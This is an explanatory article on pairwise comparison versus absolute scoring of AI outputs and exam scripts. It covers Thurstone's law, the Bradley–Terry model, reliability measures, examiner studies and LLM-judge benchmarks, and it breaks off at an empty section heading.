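# Pairwise and absolute judgements of AI output when flaws are hard to see

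## Scoring one piece and comparing two

There are two main ways to judge the output of AI systems. In absolute judgement, a judge scores a single piece of work. In comparative judgement, a judge decides which of two pieces is better. AI developers use both to test and train language models (the systems behind chatbots), and the judge can be a person or another language model. Judges can usually spot a plainly bad answer in either format, but their task is harder when two answers are both fluent and one has a defect that is easy to miss.

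In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 pairs of responses, each with one sound response and one that contains a single planted error. In one pair, a user choosing a college programme first insists on a fully online course because of unpredictable working hours. Later the user mentions a new, regular evening shift and agrees that a hybrid course, taught partly in person, is now fine, then asks for recommendations. The sound response puts the local university near the top of the list because hybrid courses are now acceptable. The flawed response still applies the old online-only requirement to every option.

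A judge who scores the flawed response alone, having half forgotten the later exchange, may well give it 80 out of 100, about what the sound response would get, because it is well organised and refers to the user's own words. With the two side by side, the judge can at least see that they differ on hybrid courses, which is a reason to go back and check. The judge may still choose wrongly. The user stated the old rule with far more force than the new one, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a judge who goes by emphasis will accept the wrong response. When language models were the judges, they gave both responses the same score in 35.9% of pairs when scoring separately, and chose the sound response in 89.0% when comparing directly. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a tie is a failure to decide and random guessing would get half of the direct comparisons right.

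Judges in the two formats also get different instructions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of each. For scoring, a language model must rate a response from 0 to 100, considering its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and reply with a single whole number. For comparison, it must pick the better of two responses to the same question, and may call a tie only if it cannot tell them apart. The four criteria in the scoring prompt are a thin version of a rubric, or mark scheme, which is a written description of what earns each score or level. A full rubric would also explain what separates a 70 from an 80, which this prompt leaves to the judge. Comparisons can work with less instruction. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, list studies whose whole instruction was a phrase such as "The better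 writing?"

AI researchers usually call scoring a single piece "pointwise scoring" and comparing two "pairwise ranking". According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters most when someone needs a calibrated score, as in grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students.

When judges set their own scale, some score everything low and others score everything high, a tendency called severity. *Psychometrics for physicians*, a guide to assessment in medical education, calls harsh assessors "hawkish" and lenient ones "dovish". If a hawkish judge gives the sound response 6 out of 10 and a dovish judge gives the flawed one 7, the flawed response scores higher, even though each judge might have preferred the sound one on seeing both. A comparison removes this problem, as Jones and Davies explain, because strict and lenient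 judges alike can only choose A or B. Having the same judges score every piece also removes much of it, since a harsh judge then marks all the pieces down.

### Noisy impressions and win rates

The theory of comparative judgement dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that people contradict themselves, as when someone compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days and may change their preference. Thurstone concluded that each look at a piece produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever piece makes the higher impression on that occasion. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse the order, so the proportion of wins measures the distance between the two pieces.

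In a companion article, Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, wrote this out as an equation:

S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the positions of the two pieces on the scale. Each σ is the size of one piece's fluctuations, r is the correlation between the two pieces' fluctuations, and x is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements A wins. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are equally large and uncorrelated, and the gap between S_A and S_B is 1.41x, in units of one piece's fluctuation. If A wins 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and A is about one unit above B.

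The correlation r measures how much a judge's impressions of the two specimens rise and fall together. A judge in a generous mood, for example, sees more merit than usual in both, and this shared effect cancels out when the judge compares them. With r at 0.5, the same gap of one unit would give A 84% of the wins instead of 76%. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, but he thought it slight for complex material such as handwriting. The law strictly describes one observer judging the same pair many times. Extending it to many observers who judge once each requires a further assumption, which he thought safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group.

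Most studies now use a close relative of this law, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn many pairwise decisions into one score per piece. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, and in practice the fitted results are usually very similar. If the gap is A's score minus B's, then

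P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

| Gap between A and B | Share of comparisons A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Jones and Davies work through an example with three invented students, whose scores are 1.65, −0.72 and 1.54. The first should beat the second in 91% of comparisons and the third in only 53%. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, with software searching for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. Judges don't need to see every pair. A hundred pieces make 4,950 possible pairs, but a common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are pieces, which here is 1,000. Determining the order of two particular pieces with close scores can take far more. One condition for fitting the model is that no group of pieces wins every comparison against the rest, because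 their fitted scores would then rise without limit.

The gap in the formula is the difference between the impressions that two pieces make. If a judge notices an error one time in five and otherwise guesses, the sound answer wins 60% of comparisons, and with enough comparisons that rate can be told apart from chance. If no judge ever notices the error and the answers are otherwise equal, the sound answer's chance of winning stays at 50%, however many comparisons are made.

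The correct answer's win rate can also fall below 50%. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reward model, a model trained on preference data (records of which answer people judged better) to predict which answer people will prefer. The question concerned Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. A correct answer explained that the cat illustrates superposition, and a wrong one was identical except that it replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models typically use to learn from pairs, a gap of 0.01 gives the correct answer a win rate of 50.2%. A third answer repeated the error and added a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, enough to beat the correct answer in about 54.5% of comparisons. Collecting more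 judgements with that bias would make the wrong order look more certain.

### Reliability when the pieces are alike

Researchers usually report how well a set of scores has worked as a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation), and the error variance is the square of the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in one piece's score. For Bradley–Terry scores, the standard error depends on how many times a piece has been compared and how evenly matched the comparisons were. A piece compared 16 times with others of equal quality has a standard error of 0.5.

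With that 0.5 held fixed, reliability depends on how much the pieces vary. If their true scores have a spread of 1.5, the reliability is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25), or 0.90, which most researchers would call very good. If the spread is only 0.5, the reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50. The judges make mistakes of the same size in both cases, but in the second case the mistakes are as large as the differences the judges are trying to measure.

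*The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* (Tighe, McManus and colleagues, 2010) showed the effect with a simulated medical exam. When 10,000 simulated candidates sat the exam twice, their two sets of marks correlated at 0.897. The 1,565 who had passed the first time then sat it a third time. Among these stronger and more similar candidates, marks from the second and third sittings correlated at 0.704, but the standard error barely changed, from 3.07 to 3.18 percentage points. Real exams for British physicians followed the same pattern. Part 2, which is open only to people who have passed Part 1, had an average reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.91 for Part 1, even though its standard error was slightly smaller.

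The size of the drop depends partly on how reliability is calculated. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* compares exams with wide and narrow ranges of marks. Under the classical calculation, reliability at the pass mark was 0.96 for the exam with the widest range and 0.56 for the one with the narrowest. Under item response theory, the figures were 0.93 and 0.83. These were different exams, so something other than the range may explain part of the difference in reliability.

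The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores from LLM judges, language models that score or compare the answers of other models, to find how much of the variation came from the systems under test. The share ranged from about 4% to 19% across four sets of questions when the pool included models going back to 2024. It was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets when the pool included only ten current frontier models. Reliability therefore depends on both the judges and the pieces they judge. A reliability of 0.9 on essays from a whole school year does not show that the same judges could tell two good essays apart, and a comparison of the two formats is fair only if both were tested on the same range of pieces.

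### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody can observe the true variance, so researchers estimate it. For scores built from comparisons, they usually use scale separation reliability (SSR). They subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the fitted scores, then divide the result by that same variance. Scores with a variance of 2.5 and standard errors of 0.5 have an SSR of (2.5 − 0.25) / 2.5, which is 0.90 again. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) proved that this is the classical reliability formula in another form.

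To estimate split-half reliability, the researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, fits the Bradley–Terry model to each group's decisions separately, and correlates the two sets of scores. Repeating this about a hundred times and taking the median makes the result less dependent on any one split. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) recalculated SSR and split-half reliability for 101 sets of comparisons and found medians of 0.91 and 0.79 respectively. Some of the difference is an artefact of fitting each set of scores to only half of the judgements. A standard correction for this, 2ρ / (1 + ρ), would raise 0.79 to 0.88.

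SSR is too high when software picks new pairs based on earlier results. Even when it doesn't, SSR can differ from split-half reliability. In one dataset with only nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 and split-half reliability was 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend a minimum SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

Both measures show how closely judges agree with each other, but neither shows whether the judges are right. Suppose every judge overlooks a false date in one essay and likes its confident style. Any random half of the judges will rank that essay high, the halves will correlate almost perfectly, and SSR will approach 1. The reliability of absolute scores has the same limit, since judges who share a blind spot will also give similar marks. Thurstone acknowledged this in 1927. His method applies to qualities with no physical measure, such as excellence in handwriting, so there is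 no objective test of a correct judgement, and he described his proportions as proportions of "similar" judgements. Verhavert and colleagues tried to find out whether SSR also reflects a correlation with the truth, but their best stand-in for the truth was the score from the full panel of judges. Measuring accuracy requires an answer from outside the panel. Liu and colleagues could count right and wrong choices in *PersEvalBench* because they had planted the errors.

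### Better than what?

Comparisons alone also don't show how good each piece is. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The three students at 1.65, −0.72 and 1.54 could equally be at 11.65, 9.28 and 11.54. Hamilton and colleagues derive the same result for the ratio form of the model, where every strength can be multiplied by a constant, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) fixes the scale by convention, making the strengths add up to one. The top student may have written a brilliant essay or the least bad of three poor ones. If both responses about college programmes had ignored the change to hybrid courses, a judge with no option to reject both would still have recorded one as the winner.

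Pairwise comparisons can produce grades if they include anchors, which are scripts whose level is already known. Jones and Davies describe studies that used scripts with known grades, or official examples from the boundary between two grades, as anchors. A new script that usually beats the boundary example gets the higher grade. These grades still depend on someone having first graded the anchors against a standard.

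## Exam scripts a few marks apart

Exam boards in England have long relied on senior examiners to help decide the boundaries between grades. Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, describe how this worked for A-levels, the exams usually taken at 18. A committee looks at scripts (a script is one student's answers to one paper) from a narrow range of marks around the likely boundary. Its members work down from the top to find the lowest mark at which they all agree that the work deserves the higher grade, and up from the bottom to find the highest mark at which they all agree that it does not. The boundary goes somewhere between the two. If everyone accepts a script with 72 marks as an A and rejects one with 68, examiners seem able to tell apart scripts that differ by only four marks.

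The marks are written on the scripts, however, so the committee may be responding more to the marks than to the work. Gill and Bramley (2013) tested how well examiners judge scripts without them. They took scripts from one History paper and one Physics paper, mostly from around the A/B boundary, and removed the marks from the scanned pages. The examiners had helped set the real boundaries for these papers, and their decisions then had implied that they could distinguish scripts three marks apart in History and six in Physics.

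Five examiners in each subject judged pairs of scripts that were between 2 and 16 marks apart, and nobody saw the same script twice. For each pair, they quickly decided what grade each script deserved and which script was better, then rated their confidence in both decisions. They could not call a tie and were told not to re-mark the work. They did not know that every script had originally earned an A, B or C. The Physics examiners finished all 450 planned pairs in two days. The History examiners were slower and completed 413, even with a sixth examiner working at home.

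The examiners gave a script its original grade 38.7% of the time in History and 24.9% in Physics. They picked the script with the higher mark in 66.1% of History pairs and 77.8% of Physics pairs. Gill and Bramley took this as further evidence that exam boards should ask examiners to compare scripts instead of grading them. The exam board OCR first used comparative judgement to help set some grade boundaries in autumn 2020, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Exam board uses comparative judgement to help set GCSE grade boundaries*.

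### Grading and comparing are different tests

Guessing accounts for a good part of the gap between 25% and 78%. Someone who tossed a coin would get half of the pairs right. The examiners had six grades to choose from, so random picks would be right only about 17% of the time, as Gill and Bramley acknowledge.

A rough correction is to measure how far each result lies between guessing and perfection. In Physics, comparisons were 56% of the way and grades 10%, so comparing still has an advantage. In History, the figures were 32% and 26%, so the advantage is small. The result also depends on what counts as guessing. One History examiner used only grades A to C, and random choice among those three would be right a third of the time. On that baseline, the History grades were 8% of the way to perfection and the Physics grades were worse than guessing.

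Experienced examiners did worse than guessing when they graded scripts, and most of their wrong grades were too low. One Physics examiner gave the original grade to only 11 of 180 scripts, but chose the higher-marked script in 78 of 90 pairs, the second-best result in the group. This examiner could evidently tell which work was better and was probably just a harsh grader. In both subjects the B grade covered only seven marks, so an examiner whose standard was seven marks too strict would misgrade every B script while still putting all of them in the right order.

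Grading therefore tests whether examiners share the committee's standard as well as whether they can see differences in quality, while comparison tests only the latter. Gill and Bramley did not check how often the grades put the two scripts in the right order, which they would have needed to do to find out whether examiners see differences more clearly when they compare. The grades were also not fully separate judgements, because each examiner graded and compared the two scripts in the same task.

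Sceptics also question the wider claim that people are better at comparing than at scoring. According to *Comparative Judgement*, a guide from another exam board, AQA, they say there is little evidence for it beyond the work of Thurstone and one later psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming held that nobody ever makes an absolute judgement, because an examiner who awards a grade is comparing the script with a remembered standard. Gill and Bramley suggest that comparing a script with a remembered standard is harder than comparing two scripts on the desk.

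The examiners in this experiment had no example scripts from earlier years. Such examples should help if memory is the weak point, but the evidence is mixed. Gill and Bramley cite an experiment by Jo-Anne Baird in which one set of examples improved the grading of Psychology scripts, while examples made no difference in English Literature. Baird (2007), in *Alternative conceptions of comparability*, draws a more negative conclusion from her own experiment. Examiners set much the same standard whether they had correct examples of grade E, grade D examples that they believed to be grade E, or no examples.

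### What counts as the right answer

In all of these figures, "correct" means that the examiner agreed with the original marks or grade. The figures therefore measure agreement with another set of judges, and they measure accuracy only as far as the original marking was right.

Markers are less consistent on long essays than on short factual answers, so the original marks probably put some of the History pairs in the wrong order. This matters most when the scripts are close, since a second marker could easily reverse two scripts with 66 and 68 marks. Gill and Bramley think this may be why the Physics examiners did better on pairs, but an earlier check of theirs gives the idea only weak support. When they reanalysed comparisons from another exam using fresh marks from a single principal examiner, the share of correct decisions hardly changed.

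Marks and overall impressions can also differ even when marking is careful, because a total combines marks from many questions. Baird points out that students can reach the same total in thousands of ways. One may answer every question fairly well, while another writes two excellent answers and leaves a third blank. These scripts can earn equal marks, but an examiner who forms an overall impression may not judge them equal. Bramley (2012), in *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*, notes that researchers have often found a mismatch between overall judgements and mark totals. Part of what looks like error in the experiment may be a different view of what makes a script good. If the examiners share that view, adding more examiners will not bring the result closer to the marks.

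### Accuracy at each gap

In Physics, accuracy mostly rose with the difference in marks, as Thurstone's theory predicts. It was 80% for scripts six marks apart. It dipped slightly at 10 and 12 marks but stayed above 80%.

In History, accuracy was 44.1% for scripts two marks apart and 75.4% at four marks, then fell steadily to 60% at 12 marks before rising to 86% at 16. Gill and Bramley call this pattern inexplicable, but small samples can explain some of it. There were roughly 70 History judgements at each of the smaller gaps and 25 or fewer at each of the larger ones. If the true accuracy were 70%, about 95% of samples of 70 would come within 11 percentage points of it, and about 95% of samples of 25 within 18 points. The 44.1% is therefore consistent with guessing, and the drop from 75.4% to 60% could be noise. The jump between two and four marks is too large to dismiss as noise. It may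 be related to the exam paper, which several examiners found hard to judge because it mixed three types of question.

Gill and Bramley also fitted a model in which the odds of a correct decision grow by a constant factor with each extra mark between the scripts. In History the factor was 1.08, a small effect but distinguishable from none. The model fitted the uneven History results badly, however. Physics examiners were more accurate than History examiners in the experiment at every gap except four marks, although the committees' decisions had suggested that the History examiners were more discerning.

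Earlier studies had also found that examiners struggle to tell apart scripts with similar marks. Gill and Bramley (2006) analysed exercises in which examiners had ranked sets of ten scripts. Among pairs just far enough apart for a grading committee to have separated them, the examiners usually ordered 60% to 65% correctly. Forster (2005) asked examiners to compare scripts no more than four marks apart in English, Business Studies and Geography. Even at four marks, their choices were barely better than chance, and the overall order matched the marks to a statistically significant degree in only one of six cases.

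The most pessimistic result comes from Baird and Dhillon (2005), who asked examiners in English and Physics to rank 14 scripts from around each of two grade boundaries, with two scripts at each of seven consecutive marks. None of the 36 correlations between an examiner's ranking and the marks was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

That test was very demanding, however. With 14 scripts, a single correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant, or about 0.77 with the usual correction for 36 tests. The narrow range of marks also lowers the correlations, because judgements are less reliable when the pieces are alike. Baird describes the actual correlations as low to moderate, which is what we would expect if examiners can detect small differences, but only weakly. In *The use of evidence in setting and maintaining standards*, Benton and Bramley (2015) also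 object that the result describes single examiners working within a tiny range of marks, and that other studies have found groups of examiners to be reasonably consistent when they pool their judgements.

### Whether judges know when they are wrong

If judges could tell which of their decisions were unreliable, an organiser could send those pairs to more people. Gill and Bramley's confidence ratings give some idea of how well this would work. The table shows how often the examiners were right at each level of confidence.

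| Confidence | Grades, History | Grades, Physics | Pairs, History | Pairs, Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 23.3% | 25.3% | 48.0% | 69.6% |
| Fairly confident | 33.8% | 19.5% | 60.5% | 73.0% |
| Very confident | 52.0% | 70.4% | 74.6% | 87.9% |

The "very confident" rating is clearly informative, but the lower two ratings are hard to tell apart in Physics, and History examiners rarely admitted to having no confidence. The doubtful decisions are still worth keeping, because Physics examiners who were not confident about a pair chose correctly 70% of the time. Even among the "very confident" choices between History scripts, a quarter went against the marks.

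The Physics examiners seemed to know that they were better at comparing than at grading. On the three-point scale, their average confidence was about 2.1 for comparisons and 1.6 for grades. The History examiners were almost equally confident in both.

In Physics, the effect of the mark gap also depended on the examiner's confidence. According to the fitted model, a typical examiner who felt very confident would be right about 66% of the time when the scripts were two marks apart and 96% when they were ten apart. For one who did not feel confident, accuracy rose only from 70% to 77%. When examiners were unsure about scripts that were far apart in marks, something about the scripts may have made them hard to judge, and Gill and Bramley suggest that grading committees might do better to avoid such scripts.

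*The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2017) looks at the same question from the judge's side. In two datasets, 49 judges compared argumentative essays by Belgian secondary students, and in a third, 13 art teachers compared pages from Dutch students' portfolios. After each decision, the judges rated how hard it had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the work and counted a decision as inaccurate if it went against the final ranking. About a fifth of decisions were inaccurate by this measure.

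Judges found pairs easier the further apart they were, except when they went against the ranking, in which case the decision felt hard whatever the gap. For pairs an average distance apart, decisions against the ranking felt 0.40 to 0.63 standard deviations harder than decisions that agreed with it. This fits the Physics results and suggests that judges have some sense that their decision is uncertain, even when the rest of the panel finds the choice obvious.

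How hard a comparison feels is a fairly weak warning signal. The gap between the essays and the accuracy of the decision together explained only 9% to 15% of the variation in felt difficulty, and some judges found everything harder than others did. Accuracy was also judged against a ranking that came from the judges' own decisions, so if they had all overlooked the same fault, choosing the faulty essay would have counted as accurate and might well have felt easy.

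### The cost of a small gap

When each judge is right only 60% of the time, the obvious remedy is to ask more judges. The number needed can be calculated from the Bradley–Terry formula, which expresses the gap between two scripts in logits.

Suppose n judges independently compare the same two scripts, and the better script wins each comparison with probability p. On average it will get a share p of the votes. The actual share varies around that average with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, p has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above one half, because 95% of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. Solving for n gives

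n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

When the gap d is small, p is close to ½ + d/4 and p(1 − p) is close to ¼. The formula then reduces to

n ≈ 10.8 / d²

The number of judgements therefore grows as one over the square of the gap. Halving the gap halves the judges' lead over chance. The random variation in the vote has to shrink by half to match, and since it falls only with the square root of the number of votes, that takes four times as many. These are the results from the full formula:

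| Gap in logits | Chance that one judge is right | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,080 |

In the Physics results, an accuracy of 80% for scripts six marks apart corresponds to a gap of 1.39 logits, or 0.23 logits per mark if the gap grows evenly. Ordering two scripts would then take about five examiners for scripts six marks apart, about 50 for two marks and about 200 for one mark. The accuracy of 60% to 65% in the 2006 study implies that each pair would need between 27 and 65 examiners, while Baird gives the average size of a grading committee as eight.

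This also helps reconcile Baird and Dhillon's result with Benton and Bramley's reply to it. One examiner can be nearly useless at ordering scripts a few marks apart while a large group does well, as long as the examiners' mistakes are independent. A grading committee's task is also easier than ordering two particular scripts, because the committee can pool judgements of many scripts at each mark to find where the standard lies.

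Scoring follows the same law. Suppose that an examiner's marks for a script vary randomly around its true mark with a standard deviation of σ, and that two scripts truly differ by D marks. If n examiners mark both scripts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Putting them in the right order 95% of the time then requires

n ≈ 5.4 σ² / D²

With σ at three marks, ordering two scripts one mark apart takes about 49 examiners, and ordering two scripts half a mark apart takes about 195. The number of examiners again rises fourfold when the gap halves. Changing the format doesn't avoid this increase, because it comes from averaging out random error.

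Detecting a one-mark gap between two scripts would take about 75 comparisons, against 49 pairs of scores, if the same examiners formed the same impressions with the same random error. Each examiner reads two scripts either way, but comparison needs more examiners because it records only which script seems better. A script that seems far better counts the same as one that seems slightly better.

Comparing can still be the better method if it removes enough error. If different people mark the two scripts, and their severity also varies by about three marks, the number of scores needed for each script doubles to about 97, while the number of comparisons stays at 75. Seeing the scripts together might also make the judges' impressions steadier. On these assumptions, comparing is better only if it cuts the variance of the difference between the two impressions by more than about 36%. Experiments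 in which people score and compare the same work could test whether it does so with real judges.

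## The same 150 essays scored four ways

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) brings together results from separate studies by Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, in which examiners scored and compared the same 150 essays. The essays came from a 2014 English Language GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16, and averaged about 500 words. Students had written a diary entry or blog post about something that changed their mind, for a maximum of 40 marks.

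The studies produced four sets of scores:

- In random comparison, 16 judges compared pairs picked at random. Each essay appeared in 13.4 comparisons on average.
- In adaptive comparison, 18 judges compared pairs that software picked using the results so far. Each essay appeared in 14.4 comparisons on average.
- In ordinary marking, 17 markers each scored all 150 essays using a mark scheme.
- The principal examiner for the paper also scored every essay alone.

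No examiner took part in more than one of these exercises. The comparison judges had marked this paper before, but the 17 markers had not.

Benton and Gallacher tested each set of essay scores by how well it predicted the students' results in the teacher-marked coursework for the same GCSE (128 students) and in the whole English Literature GCSE (121 students). Random error in the essay scores weakens these correlations, so a method that removes error should predict better. In classical test theory, the correlation equals the one that error-free essay scores would have, multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability. The other results also came from outside the panel, although the people who marked that work may have shared some of the panel's tastes.

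| Method | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|
| One marker, raw mark | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One marker, adjusted for severity | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two markers, raw average | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two markers, adjusted for severity | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| All 17 markers, raw average | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| Principal examiner | 0.608 | 0.692 |
| Adaptive comparison | 0.512 | 0.578 |
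| Random comparison | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Pseudo-comparison (marks turned into wins) | 0.562 | 0.650 |

Both kinds of comparison beat a single raw mark, as supporters of comparative judgement would expect. But the comparisons also used many judges per essay and a statistical model to combine their decisions. The other rows of the table help to separate these advantages from the effect of comparing.

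### Adjusting marks for severity

The simplest adjustment subtracts a marker's average from each of their marks and divides the result by the spread of those marks. Suppose a harsh marker averages 18 with a spread of 4, and a lenient one averages 26 with a spread of 8. A mark of 22 is one spread above average from the harsh marker and half a spread below average from the lenient one. The method assumes that the markers saw essays of similar quality, which was true here because they all marked the same 150.

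This adjustment alone removed about 40% of random comparison's lead over a single raw mark, and nearly all of adaptive comparison's lead. Benton and Gallacher also tried a more elaborate model that treats each marker as an exam question with its own difficulty, and got almost identical results. Neither method made much difference to the average of all 17 markers, because the same people had scored every essay.

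Jones (2025) did the reverse in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysing published comparison studies with raw scores in place of modelled ones. Reliability and validity fell in only about a fifth of cases. This is compatible with Benton and Gallacher's result. A judge's severity cancels out in a comparison, so a statistical model has less to correct there than in marks from different people.

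A second marker helped more than the adjustment did. Two adjusted marks per essay predicted the other results at least as well as random comparison, which used more than 13 comparisons per essay. The principal examiner, working alone, also did better than either panel of comparison judges.

### Turning marks into comparisons

Two marks and 13 comparisons are hard to set against each other, so Benton and Gallacher built what they call a pseudo-comparison from the 17 markers' scores. It works as follows:

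1. Take a pair of essays from the random comparison exercise, such as essays 131 and 20, which the first judge had compared.
2. Look up the marks that the first of the 17 markers gave to those two essays.
3. Record a win for the essay with the higher mark. If the marks are equal, pick the winner at random.
4. Repeat this for every comparison in the exercise, always replacing a given judge with the same marker.
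5. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the resulting wins and losses, exactly as for real comparisons.

If the first marker gave essay 131 a 28 and essay 20 a 24, essay 131 wins. It would also win if a stricter marker gave them 23 and 19. Several markers are needed because wins based on one marker's scores would only reproduce that marker's ranking.

The real and artificial exercises therefore used the same pairs, number of judgements and model. The main difference was that the real judges chose between two essays, while the markers had scored each essay separately. If comparing essays directly made people's judgements more accurate, the real comparisons should have predicted the other results better. They predicted coursework slightly better (0.572 against 0.562) and Literature slightly worse (0.611 against 0.650). Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two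 essays next to each other". On their account, comparative judgement works because it collects many judgements of each essay and combines them well.

The averages of all 17 marks predicted even better, at 0.660 and 0.740. They used somewhat more judgements per essay, but they also kept the size of each difference, which the pseudo-comparison discarded.

Benton and Gallacher also checked whether the two methods rewarded different things. The random comparison scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. Because the comparison scores had a reliability of 0.72, the highest correlation to expect was about 0.85, even if the averages contained no error. Comparison judges were no more inclined than the principal examiner to favour long essays.

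In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) looked at single decisions before any model had pooled them. He took pairs of exam scripts that examiners had already compared and looked up which script had the higher original mark. He then tested whether the examiners' choice or the original marks agreed better with the gap between the two students' marks on other papers for the same qualification. The marks did better in 16 of 20 data sets. Some of these sets share judges and scripts, but the marks also did better in eight of the ten exercises the sets came from. In one English Language exercise, the correlations were 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for comparisons. Comparisons did better for one Geography paper and for English Literature.

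The two scripts in a pair had usually gone to different markers, which should have put the marks at a disadvantage. Gill's result also seems to conflict with his earlier experiment with Bramley, in which examiners were better at comparing scripts than at grading them. He suggests that the mark scheme explains the difference, since examiners in the earlier experiment had to grade from their own idea of what each grade looks like. If he is right, a good rubric can make up for much of what a judge loses by not seeing a second piece of work.

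### The case for comparing

Alastair Pollitt was the first to propose comparative judgement as a replacement for marking. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) wrote that when two pieces are compared directly, "the judge's standard cancels out". A judge who uses written grade descriptions has to imagine a typical piece of work at each grade, and different judges will imagine different things. Benton and Gallacher's results weaken this argument where an exam board can adjust marks for severity, but not where each judge scores too few pieces to show how severe that judge is.

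Pollitt's other main argument is that marks may not measure the overall quality of a student's work, which he says is what an exam is meant to judge. Examiners make many small judgements and add them up, and he sees no reason to expect the total to match the quality of the whole. At the meetings that set grade boundaries, examiners find some scripts that don't deserve an A and others with lower marks that do. Marking also affects the questions, because a large exam may need hundreds of markers, so question writers avoid tasks that would be hard to score consistently, even if those tasks would test the subject better. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), Pollitt adds that people who use exam results expect a judgement of the whole.

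The pseudo-comparison is a weak test of this second argument. Each essay was a single piece of writing, so its mark didn't combine answers to dozens of short questions. The results used to test the predictions also came from marking, so noticing a valuable quality that mark schemes miss might not have improved the comparison judges' predictions. Gill acknowledges the same possibility in his own results.

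Pollitt also values being able to check individual decisions. In one of his examples, a judge preferred a script that the model gave only an 8.6% chance of winning. An organiser could send such a pair to someone else. He says the same data can always reveal a bias unless all the judges share it equally. This check would therefore miss a flaw that every judge overlooks.

In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) think that supporters of the method have relied too heavily on Laming's claim that all judgements are comparisons. Laming also called these comparisons "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can tell which of two things is greater but not reliably by how much. He used his research to argue for exam questions that markers can score objectively. Kelly and colleagues also note that Thurstone worked with things people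 can take in almost instantly, such as handwriting samples. Someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up judging each against a private standard. The comparison would then consist of two absolute judgements, which could explain why the real and artificial comparisons performed so similarly.

They also question Pollitt's view that agreement among many judges is the best evidence of validity. They cite a study in which students and teachers separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Both groups' rankings were reliable (0.89 and 0.87), but students gave more weight to recalling facts and teachers to scientific explanation.

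### What the pseudo-comparison leaves open

With about 125 students, the correlations are not very precise. If two sets of essay scores correlate at about 0.75, the difference in how well they predict has a standard error of roughly 0.05. This test therefore can't reliably detect a difference of up to 0.1, in either direction, between real and artificial comparisons. The differences between random comparison, adaptive comparison and two markers are also too small to rank them firmly. The advantage of 17 markers over one is much clearer.

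The difference between the methods could also be larger among close pairs than it is on average. Random pairing produces many pairs in which one essay is plainly better, and either method should get most of those right. When a marker gave both essays 24, the pseudo-comparison picked a winner at random, but a judge who saw them together might have found a difference. Direct comparison could help with such pairs and still produce much the same overall correlation. Benton and Gallacher did not report separate results for close pairs, which matter most when AI answers are nearly equal.

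The marks were not purely absolute judgements either. Each marker read all 150 essays and could remember earlier ones while scoring the next, so a follower of Laming could fairly object that the markers were comparing essays all along. The result is therefore less informative about how a person scores one AI answer without having seen any others.

The comparison judges also knew the paper better than the other group, which should have helped them, but they worked much faster. Reaching equal accuracy much faster could still be an advantage of comparing. None of the essays had a known, planted defect, so the study can't show whether seeing a second essay helps a judge notice an error in the first.

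### Choosing close pairs

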